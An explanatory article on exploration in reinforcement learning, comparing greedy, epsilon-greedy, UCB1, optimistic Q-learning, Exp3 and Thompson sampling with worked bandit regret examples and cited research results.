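# Exploration in reinforcement learning: whether it needs randomness, whether it should continue after success, and how to keep it safe

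## What is exploration, and why is repeating the best action so far not enough?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. Engineers use it to train robots and game-playing programs, to pick the headline or advertisement that a website shows, and to improve language models. The program acts, receives a number that measures how well it did, and adjusts what it does next, but nobody shows it the right answer. Because the number covers only the action it took, the program learns nothing about the actions it passed over. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, asks how an algorithm that always picks the first option could find out that the second is better.

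Exploration means choosing an action at least partly to learn from it, or in a way that yields new information. Exploitation means choosing the action that looks best given what the learner already knows. The two compete because a learner takes one action at a time, and the action that yields new information is often not the one that looks best.

### The basic vocabulary

Lecturers often introduce exploration with the example of choosing a restaurant. *Multi-Arm Bandit*, a set of course slides from UC Irvine, contrasts going to a favourite restaurant with trying a new one. Suppose a visitor spends a week in an unfamiliar town and eats out every evening. The visitor is the *agent*, the one who chooses. The *state* is the situation in which the visitor chooses, including the weather, which restaurants are open and how much money is left. Going to a restaurant is an *action*, and the *reward*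 is a number for how good the meal was. The week is an *episode*, a complete run from start to end, and the next visit starts afresh.

A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes a deterministic policy, which returns one action for each state, from a stochastic policy, which gives each action a probability. Going to the noodle bar when it rains and the grill otherwise is a deterministic policy, while tossing a coin to choose between them is a stochastic one.

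The *Q-value* of an action is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes that action in a given state and then follows a given policy. For example, the Q-value of eating at an expensive grill on Monday reflects both that meal and the worse meals the visitor will eat by Friday because they have less money left.

Two families of methods, Q-learning and policy-gradient methods, come up often. Q-learning estimates the Q-value of each action in each state. After every step, it moves the estimate for the action it took towards the reward it received plus the best Q-value it predicts for the next state. DQN (deep Q-network) does this with a neural network instead of a table. Policy-gradient methods directly adjust the policy's probabilities, making actions more likely if they turned out better than expected and less likely if they turned out worse. PPO (proximal policy optimization)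 is a popular version that limits how much a single update can change these probabilities. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) calls policy-gradient methods the workhorse of deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks.

If an agent had accurate Q-values, it could just take the action with the highest one. Early in learning the estimates are poor, so MIT's *Reinforcement learning*, a chapter of course notes, calls for exploration at that stage. It adds that acting completely at random is usually not the best way to explore.

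Researchers often want to know how random a policy is, and for this they use *policy entropy*. For the actions a available in one state, with probabilities π(a), it is

H = −Σ π(a) log₂ π(a),

where the sum runs over all the actions and an action with probability zero adds nothing. With two actions at 50% each, the entropy is 1 bit, the most that two actions allow. At 90% and 10% it is about 0.47 bits. A policy that always does the same thing in that state has entropy zero. The formula contains the probabilities and nothing else: no rewards, and no record of what the agent has or has not tried.

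### A gambler with two machines

The simplest version of the problem is a *bandit problem*, in which the agent repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown average rewards and its choices do not change the situation. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", so researchers call the actions *arms*. Slivkins gives the example of a news site that shows each new reader one of several headlines and counts the clicks. The full reinforcement learning problem is harder, partly because rewards can arrive late, and artint.info's *Exploration and Exploitation* notes that early estimates of a Q-value may then be unrepresentative. But a bandit problem is enough to show what goes wrong without exploration.

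The usual yardstick is *regret*, the reward lost in total compared with always taking the best action. Raw reward would be a poor measure, since some machines are more generous than others and even a foolish gambler does well among generous ones. If μ* is the average reward of the best arm and μ(aₜ) that of the arm the agent chose at step t, then after T steps

regret = T × μ* − [μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T)].

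The formula uses the arms' true averages, so a lucky payout does not reduce regret. Expected regret is the average over many runs.

Now suppose arm A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 and arm B with probability 0.6, and both otherwise give 0. B is better by 0.1 per step on average, but the agent doesn't have these probabilities. It tries each arm once, then always takes the one with the higher average reward so far. This *greedy* rule is pure exploitation after the first two pulls, so the agent's later choices depend heavily on the rewards from those pulls.

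| A's first pull | B's first pull | Probability | What the greedy agent does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 | Plays A for ever |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 | Plays B for ever |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 | Starts from a tie and may settle on either arm |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 | Stays tied until an arm pays, then plays that arm for ever |

In the top row, the agent gets stuck on A. B's average is 0. A has given a reward once, so its average can fall towards 0.5, or well below that after a run of failures, but it can never return to 0. The agent therefore never tries B again, and without another try it can never correct B's average.

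An agent stuck on A loses 0.1 per step, or about 1,000 over 10,000 steps. The agent gets stuck this way in at least a fifth of all runs, so expected regret is at least about 0.2 × 1,000 = 200. Over 100,000 steps, it is at least about 2,000. Regret that grows in proportion to time is called linear regret, and it means that the average loss per step never shrinks.

The true figure is higher because some runs in the tied rows of the table also end up on A. If the agent breaks ties with a coin toss, A has a 5/11 probability of giving the first reward after two opening failures. This case alone adds about 91 to the expected regret over 10,000 steps.

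The same problem arises with other numbers. In Foster and Rakhlin's example, one arm always gives a reward of 1/2 and the other gives 1 with probability 3/4. A single failure by the better arm, which has probability 1/4, is enough to make the greedy agent abandon it. A wider gap between the arms makes this mistake rarer but doesn't rule it out. In *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Jedor, Louëdec and Perchet, 2021), the arms give a reward with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the greedy agent still misses the better arm in at least one run in a hundred. Each such run loses 0.8 per step, so these rare runs add about 80 to expected regret over 10,000 steps.

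Foster and Rakhlin trace this failure to the fact that the agent sees only the reward of the arm it chose. This is a more basic cause than the small sample, though a longer initial test would help. If machine B displayed after every step what it would have paid, its average would climb towards 0.6 whether or not the agent played it, and the greedy rule would soon correct its mistake. Some real problems do provide this information. Slivkins gives the example of an investor who buys one stock each morning and can see in the evening how all the others changed that day, and so doesn't need to buy a stock to learn about it. But a doctor who prescribes one drug does not find out what another would have done for the same patient.

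### Epsilon-greedy and its running cost

The simplest fix is to make the agent occasionally try other actions. Under the *epsilon-greedy* rule, the agent chooses an action uniformly at random with a small probability epsilon, and otherwise takes the action that looks best so far. *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit* (2015) traces the rule to Watkins, who was interested in modelling real-world learning rather than building machines. It is still used because it takes only a line or two of code and often works. In experiments reported in *Algorithms for the multi-armed bandit problem*, Kuleshov and Precup (2014) found that epsilon-greedy and similarly simple rules beat methods with stronger theoretical backing in most settings.

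With epsilon set to 0.1 in the two-armed example, one step in ten is random, and half of the random steps go to each arm, so even an agent with a strong preference for A tries B about once in 20 steps. This lets the agent escape the trap, but escape can be slow. If the random steps were its only source of data on B, a hundred tries would take about 2,000 steps, and B's average would still typically be off by 0.05, half the gap between the arms. An unlucky start might therefore lead to a one-time loss of something like 200 in reward.

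A second loss never stops, even once the agent ranks the arms correctly. The agent still takes a random action on a tenth of its steps, and half of those go to A, where it loses 0.1 each time. The loss is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.005 per step, or 50 per 10,000 steps. This is much less than the greedy agent's 200 or more. Every epsilon-greedy run also loses roughly the same amount, whereas some greedy runs lose almost nothing and others about 1,000. But regret still grows linearly, only more slowly. With epsilon at 0.4, the loss would be 0.02 per step, which matches the minimum worked out above for the greedy agent.

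Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002) make the same point about a constant epsilon in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, and suggest shrinking epsilon as the estimates improve, which they call an obvious fix. Even with a good schedule, regret must grow at least logarithmically with the number of steps, but this is far slower than the linear growth under a constant epsilon.

### Exploration and randomness are different things

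Epsilon-greedy combines gathering information, acting at random, and continuing to vary behaviour after learning is over. Each of these can occur without the others, but epsilon-greedy is so common that people easily mistake it for the definition of exploration.

An agent can explore without randomness. If it plays action A a hundred times, then B a hundred times, and then keeps the better one, it has explored with zero policy entropy at every step. Auer and colleagues give deterministic rules that keep returning to arms they have tried too little, with regret that grows only logarithmically. Amin and colleagues follow an older distinction between two kinds of exploration. *Random exploration*, which they call undirected, selects actions by chance, regardless of what the agent is uncertain about. *Directed exploration* targets what is uncertain or little tried, and can be fully deterministic.

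An agent can act randomly without learning anything. A gambler who already knows that the two arms pay 0.5 and 0.6, but still chooses between them by tossing a coin, has a policy entropy of 1 bit and learns nothing useful. Random action is sometimes useful for other reasons, as when a rock-paper-scissors player randomizes so that an opponent cannot guess the next move.

People most often mistake variation after learning for exploration. Developers commonly freeze a trained agent, so that no further experience changes its policy. If the policy is stochastic, the agent can still act differently in the same state, as a language model does when it gives two different answers to one question. It is not exploring in any useful sense unless somebody collects the results and trains on them. An agent with a frozen deterministic policy can also vary its actions, but only because the states vary, like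 the visitor who eats noodles only when it rains.

The distinction changes how one reads the example. Early on, a random step by the epsilon-greedy agent may rescue it from a false belief about B. Ten thousand steps later the same kind of step yields one more sample of A, which will almost never alter a decision. The randomness has stayed constant while the value of the information has collapsed. (If the machines' payouts could drift over time, those late samples might become valuable again.)

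Exploration apparently doesn't need randomness in a small bandit. This is less clear in large problems, especially under *sparse reward*, where reward arrives only after a long or rare sequence of actions and an agent may have no rewards to rank its actions by. The two-armed example gives reasons both for and against exploring after the agent has found a good action. Stopping after one try of each arm fails badly in a fifth of runs, but an agent that never stops exploring keeps losing some reward.

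Exploration also has to be safe, so that an agent can go on learning without doing serious damage. Slivkins notes that bandits were originally used to design medical trials that would yield useful data with as little harm to patients as possible, and Amin and colleagues warn that random exploration can make a robot select unsafe actions repeatedly. Regret in a bandit is a poor guide to such cases because a wrong choice adds only a small loss, and the better arm is still available on the next step. But a patient may die or a robot may break, and no later action can make up for that.

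## Can an agent find reward without making random choices?

The greedy gambler got stuck on machine A because nothing ever sent it back to machine B. Epsilon-greedy sends it back by chance, but a fixed calculation can do the same job. Auer and colleagues give a rule called UCB1, short for "upper confidence bound", that involves no chance at all. The agent pulls each arm once. From then on it computes a score for every arm and pulls the arm with the highest one:

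score = average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the total number of pulls so far and n is the number of pulls of that arm. The second term is a bonus for arms that the agent has tried little. It shrinks as the agent pulls the arm, and grows slowly while the agent pulls others.

Suppose that after 100 pulls A has had 80 and averages 0.60, while B has had 20 and averages 0.50. The scores are

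A: 0.60 + √(2 × 4.605 / 80) ≈ 0.60 + 0.34 = 0.94

B: 0.50 + √(2 × 4.605 / 20) ≈ 0.50 + 0.68 = 1.18.

The agent pulls B, although A looks better. If neither average changed, the agent would pull B 29 times in a row before B's bonus shrank enough for it to switch to A. Another agent with the same history would make the same choices. Two runs can differ only because the machines pay out at random.

The bonus has this particular form because of a standard inequality about averages. For rewards between 0 and 1, the chance that an arm's average after n pulls lies more than √(2 ln t / n) below its true value is at most 1/t⁴, and the same goes for lying that far above. So the agent can pull a worse arm for only three reasons: the best arm has had very bad luck, the worse arm has had very good luck, or the worse arm's bonus is still more than half the gap between the two. The bad and good luck are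 so rare that they add only a few pulls over the whole run. The bonus stops being a reason once the worse arm has had 8 ln T / Δ² pulls, where Δ is the gap and T the length of the run. Since each such pull costs Δ, expected regret with two arms is at most

8 ln T / Δ + (1 + π²/3) Δ.

With the gap of 0.1 from the gambler's example, this guarantees a regret of at most about 1,100 over a million steps. Epsilon-greedy with epsilon at 0.1 would lose about 5,000 from its random choices alone, and the greedy agent would lose at least 20,000 on average. Over 10,000 steps the guaranteed limit is 737, which is too loose to be of much use.

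Despite its guarantee, UCB1 isn't always the best rule in practice. When Auer and colleagues ran several rules on seven bandit problems for 100,000 pulls each, epsilon-greedy with a shrinking epsilon, a randomised rule, nearly always did best. But they had to tune its schedule separately for each problem, and its performance fell quickly when they tuned it badly. A modified UCB1, for which they couldn't prove a bound, did about as well in most cases without such tuning. So random choices gave no large advantage in these tests.

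### Optimism in problems with many states

UCB1 applies a more general principle called optimism in the face of uncertainty (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012, *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*). The agent does what would be best in the most favourable environment consistent with its data. If the environment is that good, the agent collects the reward, and if not, it gets data that rule out the favourable case.

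In a problem with many states, the form of optimism that needs the least computation is to start with Q-values that are too high. Even-Dar and Mansour present this in *Convergence of Optimistic and Incremental Q-Learning* as one of two methods for exploring without randomisation. The agent always takes the action with the highest Q-value. When it tries an action, the result is worse than the inflated estimate, so the estimate falls. Untried actions keep their inflated values, so eventually one of them has the highest value and the agent takes it.

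The starting values must be high enough for this to continue until the agent has good estimates. If no reward exceeds 10 and the agent discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step, total discounted reward can't exceed 10 / (1 − 0.9) = 100. A starting value of 100 would still be too low, because a few unlucky tries could bring the estimate for a good action below that for a mediocre one. Even-Dar and Mansour set the starting value by dividing the maximum by the share of the starting value that remains in the estimate after T updates, where T is the number of tries needed for a reliable estimate. If each update moved the estimate a tenth of the way to the new result, about 12% of the starting value would remain after 20 updates, so the starting value would have to be about 820.

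An agent that starts with high value estimates is provably very likely to end up with a near-optimal policy. The policy may not be fully optimal because the initial optimism eventually fades, and a small remaining error may then go uncorrected. The proof also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, so it can recover from any mistake.

Their second method, incremental Q-learning, keeps exploring indefinitely. Each time the agent visits a state, it adds a small bonus to the score of every action it doesn't take there, and it resets an action's bonus to zero when it takes that action. The additions get smaller over time, so the agent tries inferior actions less and less often and converges to the optimal policy. Even-Dar and Mansour describe this as epsilon-greedy with the randomness removed. Epsilon-greedy takes an inferior action about once every 1/ε steps however bad the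 action is, while the incremental agent waits longer if the action's Q-value is further below the best one. In a test with 50 states and two actions in each, averaged over ten runs, the two methods behaved similarly. This single small test suggests that epsilon-greedy works because it keeps returning to neglected actions, which an agent can also do without random choices.

*R-MAX* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) applies optimism to a model of the whole environment. The agent starts with a model in which every action in every state gives the maximum reward. It works out the best policy for that model, follows it, and corrects the model as it observes what happens. Because the agent plans with the model, it will pass through several states that it knows give no reward in order to reach an action it has not yet tried. R-MAX provably reaches near-optimal average reward in polynomial time, so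 the time it needs does not grow exponentially with the size of the problem. However, it needs a separate entry for every action in every state, which is impractical for a robot with a camera because the robot may never see the same image twice.

### Deterministic exploration with neural networks

Large problems of this kind require a neural network that generalises from one state to another, and there the evidence for deterministic exploration is thinner. Griesbach and D'Eramo (2024), in *Deterministic Exploration via Stationary Bellman Error Maximization*, train two networks side by side. One learns ordinary Q-values, as in DQN. The other learns to predict where the first will be most wrong. It uses the *temporal-difference error*, the difference between the Q-value that the first network gave an action and the reward that followed plus the best Q-value in the next state. A large error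 suggests that there is something left to learn. The agent takes the action with the highest weighted sum of the two predictions:

(1 − λ) × Q-value + λ × predicted error.

Their tuning set λ to about 0.35. As the Q-values improve, the errors shrink and exploration fades without a schedule.

Two design choices made this stable. The errors change whenever the first network learns, so the second network takes a summary of the first's current state as an input. It also predicts the largest single future error instead of the sum of all future errors. With a sum, the agent could do well by prolonging an episode to collect many small errors, even though the informative event might be the one that ends the episode.

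Griesbach and D'Eramo compared this agent with epsilon-greedy on three standard small tasks: driving an underpowered car up a hill with a reward only at the top, balancing a pole on a cart, and landing a spacecraft. Over 50 runs, the deterministic agent did better during training on all three. Its lead was largest on the landing task, where the reward gives the most guidance, and both agents did surprisingly well on the hill task. The experiment shows that a neural-network agent can learn without random action noise, but it is a weak test of whether determinism helps when reward is hard to find.

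Even this agent began with a warm-up phase of random actions, which lasted 2,829 steps in the tuned version. More seriously, the method fails in most environments with unpredictable rewards. An agent that has learned machine A's average of 0.5 perfectly still has an error of 0.5 on every pull, because each pull pays either 0 or 1. This error keeps attracting the agent even though nothing is left to learn. UCB1 avoids this problem because its bonus depends on the number of pulls. Griesbach and D'Eramo had to replace the landing task's random terrain with a flat surface to keep out such errors.

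*Learning to Explore in Diverse Reward Settings via Temporal-Difference-Error Maximization* (Griesbach and D'Eramo, 2025) adds random choice back to their earlier method. One policy proposes an action to maximise reward, another proposes one to maximise temporal-difference error, and the agent picks between the two at random, with odds that depend on the gain expected from each policy. They added this to two existing learning algorithms and tested both combinations on eight control tasks. The combination that also randomised each policy's own proposals did well throughout. The other, which left the proposals noise-free, gained less from the method's refinements. Griesbach and D'Eramo take this as a hint that random exploration helps even an agent with a separate exploration objective. The evidence is only suggestive, because the two underlying algorithms also differ in other ways.

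### When an opponent can predict the agent

An agent can often do without random choices. A randomised agent could toss all its coins before the first step, record the results and follow a deterministic rule from then on. Its expected reward is therefore an average over many deterministic rules, at least one of which must do as well as the average. The same holds if the agent faces one of several environments with known probabilities. For example, the Gittins index gives an optimal deterministic rule for bandits of this sort. The argument doesn't show how to find such a rule, and choosing randomly may take much less computation than searching for one. It also assumes that the environment doesn't depend on which rule the agent uses.

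That assumption fails in a rigged casino. Suppose the owner knows the gambler's rule and sets the payouts of two machines before each round. The machines no longer have fixed averages, so regret is now the difference between the gambler's total and the total from always playing the machine that paid most over the whole run. If the rule is deterministic, the owner can work out which machine the gambler will choose next, then set that machine to pay 0 and the other to pay 1.

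After T rounds the gambler has won nothing. Exactly one machine paid 1 in each round, so the two machines' payouts add up to T, and the better machine paid at least T/2. The gambler's regret is therefore at least T/2. The proof requires only that the gambler's rule be predictable to the owner, so it applies to UCB1 as well as to cruder rules. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi point out that the owner doesn't have to watch the game, because the owner can set all the payouts in advance by simulating a deterministic gambler.

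A randomised gambler can escape this trap. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002), in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, give a rule called Exp3, which keeps a weight wᵢ for each of K arms, all starting at 1. In every round it does the following:

1. It gives arm i the probability pᵢ = (1 − γ) × wᵢ / (w₁ + … + w_K) + γ / K, where γ is a small number, and draws an arm.
2. It divides the reward x of the drawn arm by that arm's probability, which gives an estimate x / pᵢ. The other arms get an estimate of 0.
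3. It multiplies the drawn arm's weight by exp(γx / (Kpᵢ)) and leaves the other weights alone.

Dividing by the probability of choosing an arm makes up for the rounds in which the agent did not see that arm's reward. Suppose the agent chooses an arm with probability 0.2 and the arm's reward is 1. The arm gets a credit of 5 when the agent chooses it and 0 otherwise, so its average credit is 1, the same as its reward. This only works if every arm's probability is above zero.

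If the gambler knows the number of rounds and sets γ accordingly, expected regret is at most

2.63 √(T K ln K)

whatever payouts the owner has fixed. With two machines and 10,000 rounds that is about 310, compared with at least 5,000 for any deterministic rule against its worst sequence. The loss per round shrinks towards zero as the game goes on.

The protection comes from the weights, which keep every arm's probability above zero and make the next choice hard to predict. The uniform share γ/K resembles epsilon-greedy but isn't needed, and Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prove a somewhat better bound, √(2TK ln K), for a version without it. Neu, in *Explore no more*, also drops the explicit exploration term and proves strong bounds that hold with high probability, rather than just on average.

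No rule can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than √(TK) against every possible casino, whereas UCB1 achieves logarithmic growth when the averages are fixed. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe a later algorithm that comes close to both guarantees at once. Randomness helps only if the owner must set the payouts before seeing the draw, because an owner who saw it first could put the 0 on the chosen machine every time. The choice only has to be unpredictable to the owner, so in practice a deterministic generator of random-looking numbers would work as long as its starting number stayed secret.

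### When the agent learns only from its own probabilities

Policy-gradient methods need randomness for a different reason. They estimate how a small change in the policy would affect reward by averaging over actions the policy takes, so an action with zero probability never enters the average.

A small calculation shows what this does to learning. In a common set-up, the agent has an adjustable preference for each action and turns the preferences into probabilities. In a bandit, the rate at which expected reward rises with the preference for action a is

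π(a) × (average reward of a − average reward of the policy).

If the policy chooses each of the two machines that pay 0.5 and 0.6 half the time, its average reward is 0.55, and the signal for raising the preference for B, the better machine, is 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025. If B's probability has fallen to 1%, the signal is 0.01 × 0.099, or about 0.001. The signal vanishes when the probability reaches zero, even though B still pays more. The problem starts well before that point, because an action that the policy takes once in a million steps will probably be missing from a batch of a thousand.

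This shows that policy-gradient methods need chance, not that every agent needs it to find reward. Q-learning doesn't need it, because it can learn about an action from any record of someone taking it, including a record made by a deterministic rule like Even-Dar and Mansour's. Even policy-gradient methods need chance only during training. Afterward, developers can make the agent deterministic by having it always take its most probable action, although this may change how well it performs.

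### When results arrive late

UCB1 assumes that the agent sees each reward before making the next choice. A news site with thousands of visitors a minute may update its averages only once an hour. If it uses UCB1 to choose headlines, every visitor sees the same one until the next update. If that headline is a bad choice, the site repeats the mistake thousands of times and learns almost nothing about the others.

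Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, avoids this by randomising. The agent keeps a probability distribution over each arm's true average that reflects what it has seen so far. When rewards are 0 or 1, the procedure is short:

1. For each arm, count the successes S and the failures F.
2. Draw a random number for each arm from a Beta(S + 1, F + 1) distribution, a bell-like curve between 0 and 1 that is centred near the arm's success rate and gets narrower as the counts grow.
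3. Pull the arm with the highest number.
4. Add the result to that arm's counts.

In the UCB1 example, A has 48 successes in 80 pulls and B has 10 in 20. B's curve is centered lower but is much wider, and its draw exceeds A's about one time in five. That is also the probability that B is the better arm, given the data and no other knowledge. With ten times as much data and the same averages, the agent would pull B only about one time in 200.

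Epsilon-greedy with epsilon at 0.1 would pull B one time in 20 in both cases, since its random choices ignore the evidence. Thompson sampling is both random and directed, because it selects actions by chance but with odds that depend on what the agent is still uncertain about. Researchers have extended the idea to long tasks by drawing whole sets of Q-values at random. In a bandit with fixed averages and immediate results, Thompson sampling's regret grows logarithmically, essentially as UCB1's does. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi date the first proof of this to 2012, nearly eighty years after Thompson's paper.

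In *An Empirical Evaluation of Thompson Sampling*, Chapelle and Li measured the effect of delay in a simulation modelled on news recommendation. The agent chose among ten items for a million steps, and occasionally a new item replaced an old one. The table gives average regret over 100 runs for Thompson sampling and a version of UCB.

| Steps between updates | UCB | Thompson sampling | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
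| 1 | 24,145 | 9,105 | 2.65 |
| 32 | 28,148 | 9,451 | 2.98 |
| 100 | 37,141 | 11,550 | 3.22 |
| 1,000 | 226,220 | 59,256 | 3.82 |

Thompson sampling was already well ahead with no delay, so delay explains only the smaller part of its lead in the bottom row, the rise in the ratio from 2.65 to 3.82. On real data from Yahoo's front page, UCB did well when updates came every ten minutes but did worse as the delay grew. With a one-hour delay, Thompson sampling was significantly better than the other methods.

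In Chapelle and Li's advertising test, which used real pages and simulated clicks, undirected random choice reduced regret much less than Thompson sampling or UCB did. The best epsilon-greedy setting had a regret of 4.98%, practically the same as the 5.00% of an agent with no exploration rule. Thompson sampling had a regret of 3.72%, and the best UCB setting had 4.14%.

An agent can also handle delayed feedback without random choices. The site could count a pull as soon as it shows a headline, without waiting for the click. The headline's bonus would then shrink during the hour, and UCB1 would switch to another headline. In the example with A and B, the next 29 visitors would see B and the 30th would see A. But this works only if all the site's servers share one up-to-date count. With Thompson sampling, each server can make its own random draws, and the choices spread out without coordination.

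### When someone else will use the data

A company that has run one policy for a month often wants to know how another would have done. If the first policy was deterministic, its records may not be enough to tell. For example, if it showed sports news to every visitor under 30 and politics to everyone else, the company has no data on how visitors under 30 respond to politics, and running the same policy for longer won't provide any.

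Chapelle and Li could test many policies on the Yahoo data because the site had shown a random fraction of visitors an article picked uniformly at random from the pool. They had records of more than 34 million of these displays from seven days in June 2009. To evaluate a new policy, they replayed the records and kept those in which the policy would have picked the article the visitor saw. Because the articles had been picked at random, the records they kept were a fair sample of all visitors, and the click rate among them was an unbiased estimate of the policy's click rate.

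This method wastes most of the data. With about 20 articles in the pool, only about one event in 20 matches. In the advertising problem, an average of 1,364 advertisements were eligible for each page view, and matches would have been so rare that Chapelle and Li used simulated clicks instead. A log from a policy with unequal probabilities also works if the site recorded the probabilities and none was zero. Each reward is then divided by the probability of the choice that earned it, as in Exp3.

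Strict rotation would also cover all the articles, but the estimate would then assume that visitors do not happen to arrive in a pattern that matches the rotation. Randomising removes the need for that assumption. Medical trials are randomised for the same reason, and it applies whether or not the policy that collected the data was good at finding reward.

An agent therefore does not always have to act at random to find reward. UCB1 and R-MAX provably succeed without random choices, at least where the environment is not adversarial and is small enough for the agent to keep counts. Randomness does provably help when whoever sets the rewards can predict the agent. Every deterministic rule can then suffer regret that grows in proportion to time, but a randomised rule need not. Policy gradients also need randomness, but only because of how they learn. For handling late feedback and making records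 reusable, randomness is mainly an easy and reliable convenience. The question is still open for large problems with neural networks, since three small tasks with predictable rewards are not enough to settle it.

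## Can an agent that always takes its best guess still explore?

A purely greedy agent has neither UCB1's bonus nor inflated starting estimates to make it explore, so it can get stuck, as the gambler did on machine A. But the gambler's problem is unusually simple, with only two arms and a situation that never changes. In more complex problems, greedy agents often learn well, sometimes better than agents built to explore.

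### When users differ

In a *contextual bandit*, the agent sees facts about each case before it chooses, as a doctor sees a patient's records before prescribing. *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi, 2017) studies a version in which the reward is a weighted sum of those facts plus noise, and each arm has its own unknown weights. The greedy agent estimates the weights by regression and picks the arm with the highest predicted reward.

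Suppose patients differ in one measurement x, spread evenly between −1 and 1. Drug A's benefit is a times x, and drug B's is b times x. If the agent estimates that a is larger than b, it gives A to patients with positive x and B to the rest. If it ranks a and b in the wrong order, the groups swap drugs. Each drug still goes to half the patients, so the agent keeps collecting data on both and the regression corrects the error.

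Bastani and colleagues call the general condition *covariate diversity*. If X is the list of facts about a case, then for every direction u the smallest eigenvalue of

E[ X Xᵀ × 1(Xᵀu ≥ 0) ]

must be at least some fixed λ₀ above zero. The factor 1(Xᵀu ≥ 0) keeps only the cases on one side of a cut through the origin, so the condition means that each side still varies in every direction, however one makes the cut. A greedy agent with two arms divides the cases in just this way. Each arm therefore gets a guaranteed share of varied cases, and regret grows only logarithmically, the slowest growth that any algorithm can achieve here.

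The condition fails if X includes a constant, the usual way to allow for one drug being better for everybody. The agent can then conclude that A is worse for every patient and never prescribe it again. The guarantee also covers only two arms. With more arms, or without diversity, greedy choice succeeds only some of the time. Bastani and colleagues therefore propose an algorithm that starts greedy, tests whether its estimates are converging fast enough, and explores only if they are not.

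Even a little random variation in the facts about each option can be enough for a greedy agent to explore. *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm* (Kannan, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) lets an adversary choose these facts, then adds random noise with standard deviation σ. If all options share the same weights, the greedy agent needs no starting data, and its regret over T rounds with d facts is at most about √(Td)/σ², ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving σ quadruples this bound. If each option has its own weights, the agent first needs some examples of every option, because choosing one no longer gives information about the others. Without those examples, regret can grow linearly with T even in simple problems.

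The motive for this work is partly ethical. Kannan and colleagues point out that exploring in a drug trial or a parole decision can mean harming one person to benefit later ones. Greedy choice also has practical support. Bastani and colleagues cite a test on 524 public datasets in which it beat a wide range of bandit algorithms on more than 400.

### When there are many good arms

A large number of arms can also make up for a lack of deliberate exploration. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms* (Bayati, Hamidi and colleagues, 2020) studies problems with at least as many arms as the square root of the number of steps, such as 100 or more arms over 10,000 steps. An online shop choosing which product to recommend easily meets this condition.

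The greedy agent tries each arm once and will abandon many good ones after bad luck, but it needs only one good arm whose average stays high. An arm that pays 1 with probability 0.9 or more, and otherwise 0, has at least a 20% chance of keeping its average above 0.8 forever, by a lemma from Bayati and colleagues. Among 200 arms with probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 20 are this good. The chance that all 20 averages fall to 0.8 at some point is at most about 0.8²⁰, or 1%. If even one stays above 0.8, the agent can't settle on an arm that pays less than 0.8 on average, because that arm's average would eventually drop below the better arm's.

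For rewards of 0 or 1, regret grows roughly as the larger of k and T/k, where k is the number of arms and T is the number of steps. Regret is therefore lowest when k is about √T, so an agent with more arms does best by picking about √T of them at random and ignoring the rest. In a simulation with 300 arms and 8,000 steps, a greedy agent that did this beat every other method tested. With only eight arms, ordinary greedy choice did much worse.

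Jedor and colleagues prove similar near-optimal bounds for infinitely many arms, provided that good arms are fairly common. If one arm in a thousand were good and the rest poor, a single unlucky pull of the good arm could again stop the agent from ever trying it again.

### When greedy choice gets stuck

Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, give an exact condition for failure when the agent knows something about how the arms' rewards are related. The agent has a finite list of possible reward functions, each of which gives every arm an average. It picks the function that best fits its data and plays that function's best arm. Greedy choice fails if the list contains a *decoy*, a false function whose best arm is not really the best but pays exactly what the decoy predicts:

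f_decoy(a_decoy) = f_true(a_decoy) < f_true(a_best).

In the gambler's case, A pays 0.5 on average and B pays 0.6. The belief that A pays 0.5 and B pays 0.3 is a decoy. While the gambler plays A, every result fits the decoy as well as it fits the truth. A gambler who knew that the two averages add up to 1.1 could rule out the decoy, since an average of 0.5 for A would imply 0.6 for B.

If the list contains no decoy, regret grows logarithmically whatever data the agent starts with. With a decoy, an agent that starts with one sample per arm has some chance, possibly very small, of playing the decoy arm for ever, so its expected regret grows linearly. Slivkins and colleagues also show that a problem without decoys is easy for any algorithm that stops playing arms it has identified as inferior. So when greedy choice succeeds in this sense, it is mostly because the problem is easy.

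Decoys are common. Suppose a web page can have a picture or not, and a long headline or a short one. Including the picture adds 0.6 to the reward and omitting it subtracts 0.6, while a long headline adds 0.2 and a short one subtracts 0.2. An agent that always shows the picture with a short headline earns 0.4. It would earn the same if the picture and the short headline were each worth 0.2, in which case this page would be the best one possible. Slivkins and colleagues prove that almost all problems with such additive rewards have a decoy, as do almost all problems in which similar arms have similar rewards. Diverse users remove the decoys in the additive case but generally not in the other. A longer initial test does not guarantee success either, since *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) cites proofs that greedy choice fails with substantial probability even after many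 initial samples.

Linear regret matters less if the problem ends soon. Zhou, Li and Wang (2026), in *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits*, score each arm by

(successes + α) / (pulls + β),

which amounts to adding imaginary results, and always play the highest score. Take the gambler whose first pull succeeded on A and failed on B, and add five imaginary successes in five imaginary pulls to each arm. The scores are 6/6 and 5/6, and two failures in a row on A lower its score to 6/8 and send the gambler back to B.

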